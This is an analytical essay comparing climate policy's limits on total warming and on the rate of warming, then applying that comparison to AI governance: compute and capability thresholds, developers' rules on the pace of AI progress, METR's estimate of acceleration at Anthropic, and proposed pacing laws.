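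Jaeger and Jaeger tested two justifications for the 2°C limit. One was that warming beyond 2°C would be catastrophic, in which case evidence about abrupt changes should point to a threshold near that temperature. But simulations suggested that the Atlantic overturning circulation would continue under warming of up to 2.5°C, while experts' estimates of the chance that it would break down this century ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Evidence on sea level pointed to a stricter limit, since 2°C of warming might raise the sea by more than 30 metres over thousands of years.

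The other possible justification was that 2°C gave the best balance of costs and benefits, as the European Commission suggested in 2005. Using the figures the Commission quoted, Jaeger and Jaeger calculated that tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5 per cent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 per cent. On these figures, the best limit would be 1°C or even 0.5°C, but discounting future damage could raise it above 2°C.

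The limit on total warming may have outlasted the limit on speed because it seemed more convincing. A missing threshold cannot by itself explain the difference. Advocates of 2°C could say that humans had never lived in a warmer world, which is easy to grasp. An equivalent claim about speed depends on the period over which one measures past warming. Interest in tipping points also grew in the 2000s, and most people understood these as temperatures to stay below, although some systems can tip because of the speed of change.

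### Noise in the rate of warming

Natural swings make the rate of warming hard to measure over short periods. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2014 put warming from 1998 to 2012 at 0.05°C per decade, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.15°C. The period began with a strong El Niño, which flattened the trend. From 1951 to 2012 the rate was 0.12°C per decade, with a range of 0.08 to 0.14°C. The rate was therefore comfortably within the AGGG's limit over the shorter period but probably just outside it over the longer one.

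A ten-year trend is worse. If the world warms steadily and each year departs from the trend at random, the uncertainty of the measured rate is proportional to

1 / √(*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of years. The table scales the IPCC's uncertainty of ±0.10°C over 15 years to other periods.

| Length of record | Uncertainty (°C per decade) | Measured rate if the true rate is 0.1°C per decade |
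|---|---|---|
| 10 years | ±0.18 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| 15 years | ±0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 20 years | ±0.06 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 30 years | ±0.04 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

Over ten years, then, a world warming at exactly the AGGG's limit could appear to be cooling or warming at nearly three times the limit. No government would accept costly obligations on such evidence. The uncertainty shrinks quickly with longer records, though probably less quickly than the table implies, because warm years tend to cluster. For 1951–2012 the formula gives about ±0.01°C, whereas the IPCC's range is about ±0.03°C. Even if the true uncertainty over 30 years were double the table's figure, scientists could still roughly tell 0.1 from 0.2°C per decade.

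Total warming is much easier to measure, relative to its limit, than the rate of warming. Natural variability made 2024 warmer than the underlying trend by 0.15°C, less than a tenth of the 2°C limit, while the uncertainty of a ten-year trend is almost twice the AGGG's limit on the rate. But total warming has to be averaged over time too. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C defined warming as a thirty-year average centred on the date in question. Under a strict reading, scientists could confirm a breach only fifteen years after it happened, unless they projected the trend forward.

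Researchers knew about this problem in the 1990s, and Petschel-Held and colleagues conceded that it limited the use of their window. There is no evidence that it influenced the ministers in 1996, who were confident enough about the rate to cite it. Knutti and colleagues consider a cap on short-term rates problematic for the same reason, but add that limits on longer trends have received little attention, "maybe unjustifiably so". Noise is a good argument against a ten-year limit, but not against a thirty-year one.

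### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Another advantage of a level target is that it translates into a **carbon budget**, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a given level. In 2009 several research groups, including those of Malte Meinshausen and Myles Allen, showed how closely peak warming follows total emissions. For carbon dioxide alone, the relationship is roughly

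*W* = *k* × *E*

where *W* is peak warming, *E* is total emissions since industrialisation began and *k* is a constant. With *k* at 2°C per trillion tonnes of carbon, a 2°C limit allows a trillion tonnes and a 1.5°C limit allows 750 billion. The relationship is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the ocean also becomes less effective at absorbing carbon and heat. The constant itself is uncertain, and in 2013 the IPCC put it between 0.8 and 2.5°C per trillion tonnes.

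Knutti and colleagues point out that every tonne emitted uses up part of the budget, no matter where or when, and that warming stops only when emissions fall to nearly zero. At the emissions rate of the time, the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C would have lasted about 30 years. Countries could in principle divide what remained among themselves.

However, the same equation works for speed, because yearly emissions determine how fast the world warms. A limit of 0.1°C per decade allows about 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which countries could also divide. Industrialised countries had already accepted targets for their yearly emissions at Kyoto. A budget has the clear advantage of showing that emissions must end, since a world that emitted 5 billion tonnes every year would always meet the rate limit but keep getting warmer. Methane and sulphate pollution also complicate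 the calculation more for speed than for total warming.

The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. European ministers chose the 2°C limit thirteen years before the 2009 papers, and Meinshausen and his co-authors started from that limit. Some scientists had understood the connection earlier. In 1999, Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated a fixed total of emissions for 2°C, but they derived it from a window that also limited the speed of warming.

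Before Copenhagen, negotiators may even have valued a temperature limit because it didn't specify how much carbon anyone was agreeing to emit. Cointe and colleagues argue that large emerging economies found it less restrictive than a limit on concentrations for this reason, as it left them room to argue about how to share the cuts. Neither Copenhagen nor Paris divided a global carbon budget among countries. The budget therefore helps to explain why the limit on total warming lasted and why so many governments later adopted net zero targets, but not why governments first chose that limit.

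### A limit the world was already breaking

The two limits also differed in when warming would exceed them. Around 2020, the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *From Emissions to Climate risk* put the trend of the previous 50 years at just under 0.2°C per decade, so the world was exceeding the AGGG's rate limit throughout the negotiations. In 1996 it was still 1.3°C below the 2°C ceiling, which would have taken 65 years to reach at 0.2°C per decade.

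In the Dutch safe landing analysis, the 2°C limit on its own required almost nothing before 2010, whereas a limit of 0.1°C per decade ruled out any growth in global emissions. A minister could therefore support 2°C and leave most of the cuts to successors. The MIT Climate Portal quotes the view that in the early 1990s such a goal "seemed both ambitious and achievable". Knutti and colleagues describe 2°C as a compromise between what policymakers thought tolerable and what they thought realistic.

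This explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is about why governments liked 2°C, not why they rejected a limit on speed. They could also have chosen a looser rate limit, the WBGU's 0.2°C per decade, which by the Dutch calculations would not have required immediate cuts either.

The Paris Agreement is another difficulty, because governments accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration when Knutti and colleagues thought the world was unlikely to achieve it without overshooting first. Evidently governments will adopt goals they expect to miss. But in 2015 the world had not yet warmed by 1.5°C. A government that adopts a limit already exceeded must explain its failure immediately, which is much less comfortable than failing a decade or two later.

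### Damage to people and economies

The AGGG had worried above all about ecosystems, but later work dealt much more with harm to people and economies. Only one of the IPCC's five reasons for concern is mainly about threatened ecosystems. In 2001 Martin Parry and colleagues estimated how many millions of people would face hunger, malaria, flooding and water shortage at different temperatures. The Commission's 2005 case for 2°C used percentages of world output, as did Nicholas Stern's review for the British government a year later.

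Limits on total warming may have replaced limits on speed partly because much of the newer research presented its results by temperature. The case for limiting speed would also have weakened as forests became less central to the research, if it rested on how slowly forests move. Both explanations are inferred from what researchers studied, and the WBGU's reasoning contradicts the one about forests. The council derived its limit on total warming from concern for ecosystems and its limit on speed from economic costs. Economic damage can also depend on speed, since people can adapt roads, dams and buildings more cheaply when they have more time.

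Ecologists were still interested in setting limits, but the case for protecting ecosystems was increasingly made in terms of levels of warming. Hare's 2003 review for the WBGU devoted much of its length to species and ecosystems, but arranged the damage by degrees of warming. By 2006 James Hansen and colleagues were arguing that more than 1°C above the temperature in 2000 would be dangerous, partly because it would drive species extinct. It is also hard to explain the European ministers' decision to leave out the rate limit by pointing to Parry's estimates and the five reasons for concern, because these appeared five years later.

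### One round number

Jaeger and Jaeger think the 2°C limit succeeded because it gave many different actors something to agree on, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If a dozen strangers must meet in Paris at noon without arranging a place, many will go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the others to think of it. A speed limit of 50 km an hour in towns works in a similar way. Nothing special happens at 50, but a familiar round number is more useful than an exact one because people can agree on it.

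They apply this to the choice between the two kinds of limit, and judge 2°C a better focal point than "a combination with temperature increase per decade". Thomas Stocker, a co-chair of the IPCC, similarly told Carbon Brief that the target was "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand and communicate". Several writers compare 2°C to a speed limit on a road, which is odd because 2°C limits total warming rather than its rate.

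The best evidence comes from Cointe and colleagues, who counted how often different goals appeared in a large collection of negotiating texts, scientific papers and official reports. Mentions of 2°C and of concentration targets followed similar patterns until talks on a long-term goal began in about 2007. Mentions of 2°C then rose sharply, and concentration targets eventually dropped out of the draft agreement for Copenhagen. Scientists could measure concentrations more precisely, but temperature meant more to non-specialists and was vague enough for countries to interpret differently.

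That vagueness made the 2°C limit durable. In 1996 the European ministers had paired it with 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. By the time of the Copenhagen talks, scientists more often associated it with 450 parts per million of all greenhouse gases combined, a much stricter requirement. The limit stayed the same while the cuts it implied became far deeper, whereas a concentration target would have needed renegotiating.

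Agreement was still difficult. American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2°C from a draft that Merkel proposed for the 2008 G8 summit. China suggested measuring progress by energy efficiency instead, but found little support. According to Cointe and colleagues, the large emerging economies eventually accepted 2°C because they were caught between that failed proposal and the poorer countries' demand for 1.5°C.

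This evidence concerns the choice between limits on temperature and limits on concentrations. Limits on speed had largely disappeared from the negotiations by then, so the evidence cannot directly show why they were dropped. 0.1°C per decade is also arguably as round a number as 2°C. A rate limit was complicated because it needed an averaging period and, in the WBGU's version, changed with the temperature. The Paris Agreement then added a second, less round number, 1.5°C, which suggests that simplicity matters less when enough countries care about the difference.

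Convenience and timing probably explain the change better than any scientific discovery. European ministers had a reason to choose a limit that was simple and still some way off, and later negotiators inherited it. Noise and carbon budgets gave scientists good reasons to keep working with that limit, but neither Jaeger and Jaeger nor Cointe and colleagues describe governments weighing the two kinds of limit and rejecting the one on speed.

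### What a limit on total warming leaves out

A limit on total warming does not distinguish between reaching 2°C in 50 years and reaching it in 200. It also does not specify whether temperatures may exceed the limit temporarily. Knutti and colleagues point out that governments could read 2°C either as a line they must never cross or as a long-term goal, and that some losses, such as extinctions, would remain after temperatures fell.

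Even the starting point for measuring total warming is unsettled. IPCC reports have used both 1750 and 1850–1900 to represent the pre-industrial climate. Paglia and Isberg report that government delegations argued over whether to call the later period pre-industrial, and that the IPCC removed the label from a draft. Ed Hawkins and colleagues, whom they cite, prefer 1720–1800 because fossil fuel burning was already well under way by 1850. IPCC reports use 1850–1900 largely because reliable thermometer records from before then are too sparse. Uncertainty about the baseline affects estimates of how much warming remains under a limit on total warming, but hardly affects measurements of the present rate.

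Local changes can differ greatly from the global average. In the climate models that Knutti and colleagues examined, some places on land warm by up to 5°C when the world warms by 2°C, and local rainfall can fall by more than 20 per cent or rise by more than 30 per cent. Harm can also grow quickly before warming reaches the limit. Knutti and colleagues cite an estimate that very hot days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as common with 2°C.

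Other changes follow surface temperature only loosely. Carbon dioxide makes the ocean more acidic whatever happens to the temperature, and the sea would keep rising for centuries after warming stopped. The ocean takes up over 90 per cent of the extra heat, and most of that doesn't show up in surface measurements.

Finally, a limit on total warming gives no date for starting to cut emissions. In 2016, Knutti and colleagues judged that the 2°C target had been useful for anchoring discussion but ineffective at producing the necessary cuts. They thought governments should spend less time debating the final limit and more on how to start cutting emissions, and noted that keeping the rate of warming low would favour rapid cuts.

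## Limits on speed and limits on capability in AI policy

AI policy, like climate policy, relies mainly on levels. Laws in Europe and the United States apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of computing power, and developers' own safety policies apply once a model can do certain dangerous things. Both apply regardless of how quickly the developer reached the threshold. Rules about the speed of progress are newer and fewer, and so far the only ones in force are those that companies have written for themselves.

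The 2°C limit is a maximum, whereas a company may cross most AI thresholds as long as it takes on extra duties.

### Compute and capability thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can change the threshold.

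California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

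Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. But it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and a finished model often does better if it computes for longer on each answer, which doesn't count towards either threshold.

A **capability threshold** avoids this problem by referring to what the model can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In an earlier edition, METR (2025) looked for several common components, including the thresholds themselves, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained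 model), measures against misuse, and conditions for halting deployment, under which a company promises not to deploy a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. California's law requires the largest developers to explain their thresholds, but lets each developer choose where to set them.

Such a policy can slow a company down only if the company's models improve faster than its safeguards. A company whose safeguards are ready may go from one threshold to the next as fast as it likes.

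### Rules about the speed of progress

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented rule about speed. An older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in training compute, with better algorithms counted as extra compute. Anthropic estimated that this growth averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

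Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new text described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, the company clarified that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is a lower bar because research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. The May 2026 update revised a different threshold and did not change this one.

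The threshold applies whether the doubling has happened or the company only expects it. In November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold based on the progress it expected. Acting on a forecast makes sense if safeguards take time to build, and the AGGG counted committed warming for a similar reason. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

The main consequence of meeting the threshold is closer scrutiny through Anthropic's risk reports, which estimate the dangers of its models. Meeting it does not oblige the company to slow down. Anthropic (2026) describes the whole policy as voluntary, and the April update states that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

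The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. The lower one, "High", is a level of capability. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model can reach the upper one, "Critical", through either capability or speed. It can work as a superhuman research scientist, or it can produce "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks instead of about twenty. The faster pace must last for several months.

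At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That is a much stronger consequence than Anthropic's, but it takes effect at five times the earlier pace rather than twice. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace before this test showed that the threshold had been crossed. The test for a superhuman researcher is meant to give an earlier warning.

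In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would write a limit on speed into law. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It gives less attention to the provision on speed, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the most important part of the bill.

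Under the provision, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, could require developers of frontier (the most advanced) models to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to their work. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues take to mean that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

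That wording contains no number, unit or averaging period, but it allows for a limit on either growth in capabilities or inputs such as computing power. Capability growth is what matters, as warming is for the climate, while inputs are easier to measure and control, as emissions are, so limiting them may be more practical.

| Rule | What is measured | Over what period | Who measures it | What follows |
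|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Progress in AI capabilities, compared with 2018–2024 | One year, observed or expected | Anthropic, with outside reviewers | Closer scrutiny, but no duty to slow down |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | Time taken for a generational improvement, compared with 2024 | Several months | OpenAI | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
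| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | Not specified in the provision | Companies, with government evaluators working inside them | Companies must stay within the bounds |

Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost at once, but based on how dangerous a model is, not how fast the company is moving. The two rival bills in Congress also deal mainly with levels of capability. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

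### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Enforcing such a rule requires measuring how fast AI is improving. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

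The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

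Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

This matters because Anthropic's threshold is about AI doubling the rate of progress. If progress is *x* times as fast as before and 80 per cent of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the rate to

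1 + 0.8 × (*x* − 1)

times the earlier one. The table applies this to METR's estimates.

| Estimate | All causes | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Lowest result with other methods of analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Highest result with other methods of analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

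*Speed of progress as a multiple of the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column assumes the same 80 per cent share throughout.*

On the main estimate, Anthropic's rate of progress has almost doubled, but AI alone has not doubled it. For AI alone to account for a doubling, the overall rate would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace. Climate scientists also have to choose between using all observed warming and using only the part people caused, but they disagree far less about how large that part is.

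Anthropic's policy compares progress with the pace in 2018–2024, but METR used a later baseline. If progress had already sped up by 2024, the present pace would be more than twice the policy's baseline, even though it is only about twice METR's. METR's measurement also compares roughly one year of scores with the previous nineteen months. A few unusually good models could shift a trend that short, much as an El Niño can distort a ten-year temperature trend.

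It is also unclear whose progress should count. METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. The tests also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to progress on messier work.

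Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Any rule about speed faces this difficulty, since competitors may learn how to go faster from the evidence that a company has done so. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Outsiders still cannot fully check its result, as they could check a rate of warming by recalculating it from the temperature records.

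Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the missing evidence can matter. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which is too uncertain to show whether the true figure was below the threshold of 2.

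In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning.

The evidence was even weaker earlier in the year. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little information about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In the same month, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

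### Proposals to limit the pace

The argument for limiting the speed of AI progress closely resembles the one for limiting the speed of warming. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026). He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their models safer. He also thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

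Amodei did not turn this into a permitted rate of progress. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation based on five principles, one of which is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. He suggests a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

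A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself, but not the size of each improvement. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds a year in which a new model helps build the next, and a 90-day wait about four. Progress could still be very fast if each round brought a large enough improvement.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which would allow 26 rounds a year. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competition. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says the company may lengthen it.

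Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much these measures would delay AI progress, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of training would cause a delay of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is a slight underestimate.

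In these projections, the first delay is about as long as the waiting period, and the second is at most about twice as long. The wait therefore seems to postpone the acceleration more than it slows it. Even the projected effect of the longer wait is generous, because Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities".

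In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computers, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then have to move computing power from research that makes models more capable to serving customers and to safety research. In one example disclosure, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to capabilities research. A cap of 15 per cent would cut that by about three-quarters.

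Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They calculated the delay from a given cap, whereas the WBGU worked backwards from a tolerable climate to the permitted emissions. They think a year would probably not be enough, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

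How much time is enough depends on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, and this is where Lifland and Amodei differ most. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. Since America's lead over China is much shorter, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

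Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether to limit the level of capability or the rate of progress. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for research. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a regime that responded to the actual risk of each model would be ideal if it worked well, since companies could move quickly where they had a strong case that it was safe. But judging risk is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could more easily misuse such a regime than a cap on compute, which is cruder but easier to check.

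The main competitors would also have to accept any limit. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Scientific American found that the idea had few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't consider it a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's later delays, though short, are some evidence against his view.

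The most ambitious bill so far is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) explains that the bill would also make developers wait before using new models for AI research, and that it could lead to limits on both the speed of capability growth and the absolute level of capability. The AGGG and the WBGU likewise combined a rate limit with a level limit for warming. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks runaway self-improvement could be less than a year away. A year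 earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

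## Trying the same derivation for AI capability growth

To derive a tolerable rate of warming, researchers needed a measure of change, the speed at which forests or societies adapt, a conversion between the two, a judgement about how far adaptation may fall behind, and something governments can control. AI has rough counterparts for all of these except the judgement, because nobody has measured how far institutions can safely fall behind AI.

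| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of change | Global mean temperature | Time horizon |
| Speed of adaptation | Migration rate of trees | Time needed to make and apply a rule |
| Conversion | Distance that temperature zones move per degree | Doublings of the time horizon while a rule is being made |
| Tolerable lag | Expert judgement, such as the WBGU's 5 per cent of world product | Not measured |
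| What policy can control | Emissions | Computing power for research, waiting periods |

### Measuring AI progress

The best-known measure of AI progress is the **time horizon**, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mainly software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks.

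METR then fits a curve to each model's results. As Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains, the curve is the S-shaped one that psychologists use for exam questions. It can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*α*)

where *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *α* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *α* is 1, the model succeeds at a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and at 9 per cent of tasks ten times as long.

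As with warming, the rate depends on the period. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

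The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A limit on speed needs only the trend, so it can rely on the doubling time. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

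A bigger weakness is that most of the tasks are ones a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. METR asked some to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models have improved quickly on this kind of task too. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

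Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. That omission can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of the time horizon used to correspond to about five points, o3 was more than four doublings ahead.

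### How long institutions take

Laws, safety research, computer security and public opinion all have to adapt to AI, and they do so at different speeds. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI already moves too fast for institutions. Legislating becomes difficult if developers can produce a new generation of models in less time than it takes to pass a bill. Security teams may still be dealing with one powerful model when an equivalent becomes free to download.

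The time needed to make a law is the easiest of these to measure. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force three years and three months later, in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal. California's Senate Bill 53 took about a year, from its introduction in early 2025 until it took effect in January 2026, or about two years counting the broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Three years is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for a large new law, though it can take less time.

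A company can adapt faster than a legislature. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each developer work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current safety processes, then promise not to go faster. This is closer to the climate derivation than any of the waiting periods or compute caps in current proposals, because it starts from a speed of adaptation. But each developer would estimate that speed itself and would have a commercial reason to overestimate it.

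### A worked example

Suppose a rule takes three years from proposal to application, and legislators write it for the models they know at the start. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they double ten times before the rule applies, a 1,024-fold increase. A rule written when the best models could do 27-hour tasks would then apply to models that could independently do tasks of about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

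Now suppose the rule still works if models have moved on by *n* doublings, but no more. If it takes *L* years to make, the fastest tolerable growth per year is

*g* = 2^(*n* / *L*) − 1

Allowing one doubling in three years gives growth of 26 per cent a year. Allowing two gives 59 per cent.

| Time to make the rule | Doublings at the present pace | Growth a year if one doubling is tolerable | If two are | If three are |
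|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 | 100% | 300% | 700% |
| 3 years | 10 | 26% | 59% | 100% |
| 4 years 3 months | 14 | 18% | 39% | 63% |

Growth is now about 900 per cent a year, faster than any figure in the table. The tolerable rate depends only on how long rules take to put in place and how many doublings can occur before they stop working. The current growth rate determines how much developers would have to slow down to reach the tolerable rate.

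There are records of how long rules take to make, but no such evidence for *n*, so the result can be almost anything. If a rule takes three years and five doublings are tolerable, time horizons could grow by 217 per cent a year, doubling every 7.2 months, which is only a little slower than they grew from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who thinks the 2019–2025 pace was acceptable, and that rules take three years, has in effect accepted a lag of between five and six doublings.

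The AI Act offers one crude clue. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and European legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Time horizons doubled about three times between those dates, by METR's long-run trend, which suggests that three doublings can be enough to make a draft law out of date. But this is a single case, and the sudden popularity of chatbots probably mattered more to legislators than the length of task a model could complete. They also repaired the draft before it became law.

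Researchers could look for better evidence by testing existing safeguards against each new generation of models and counting how many times capability doubles before each safeguard fails. A filter against dangerous requests and a company's procedure for reviewing AI-written code would probably fail after different numbers of doublings, just as great tits and gulls have different critical rates. Even with this evidence, someone would have to choose which failures matter.

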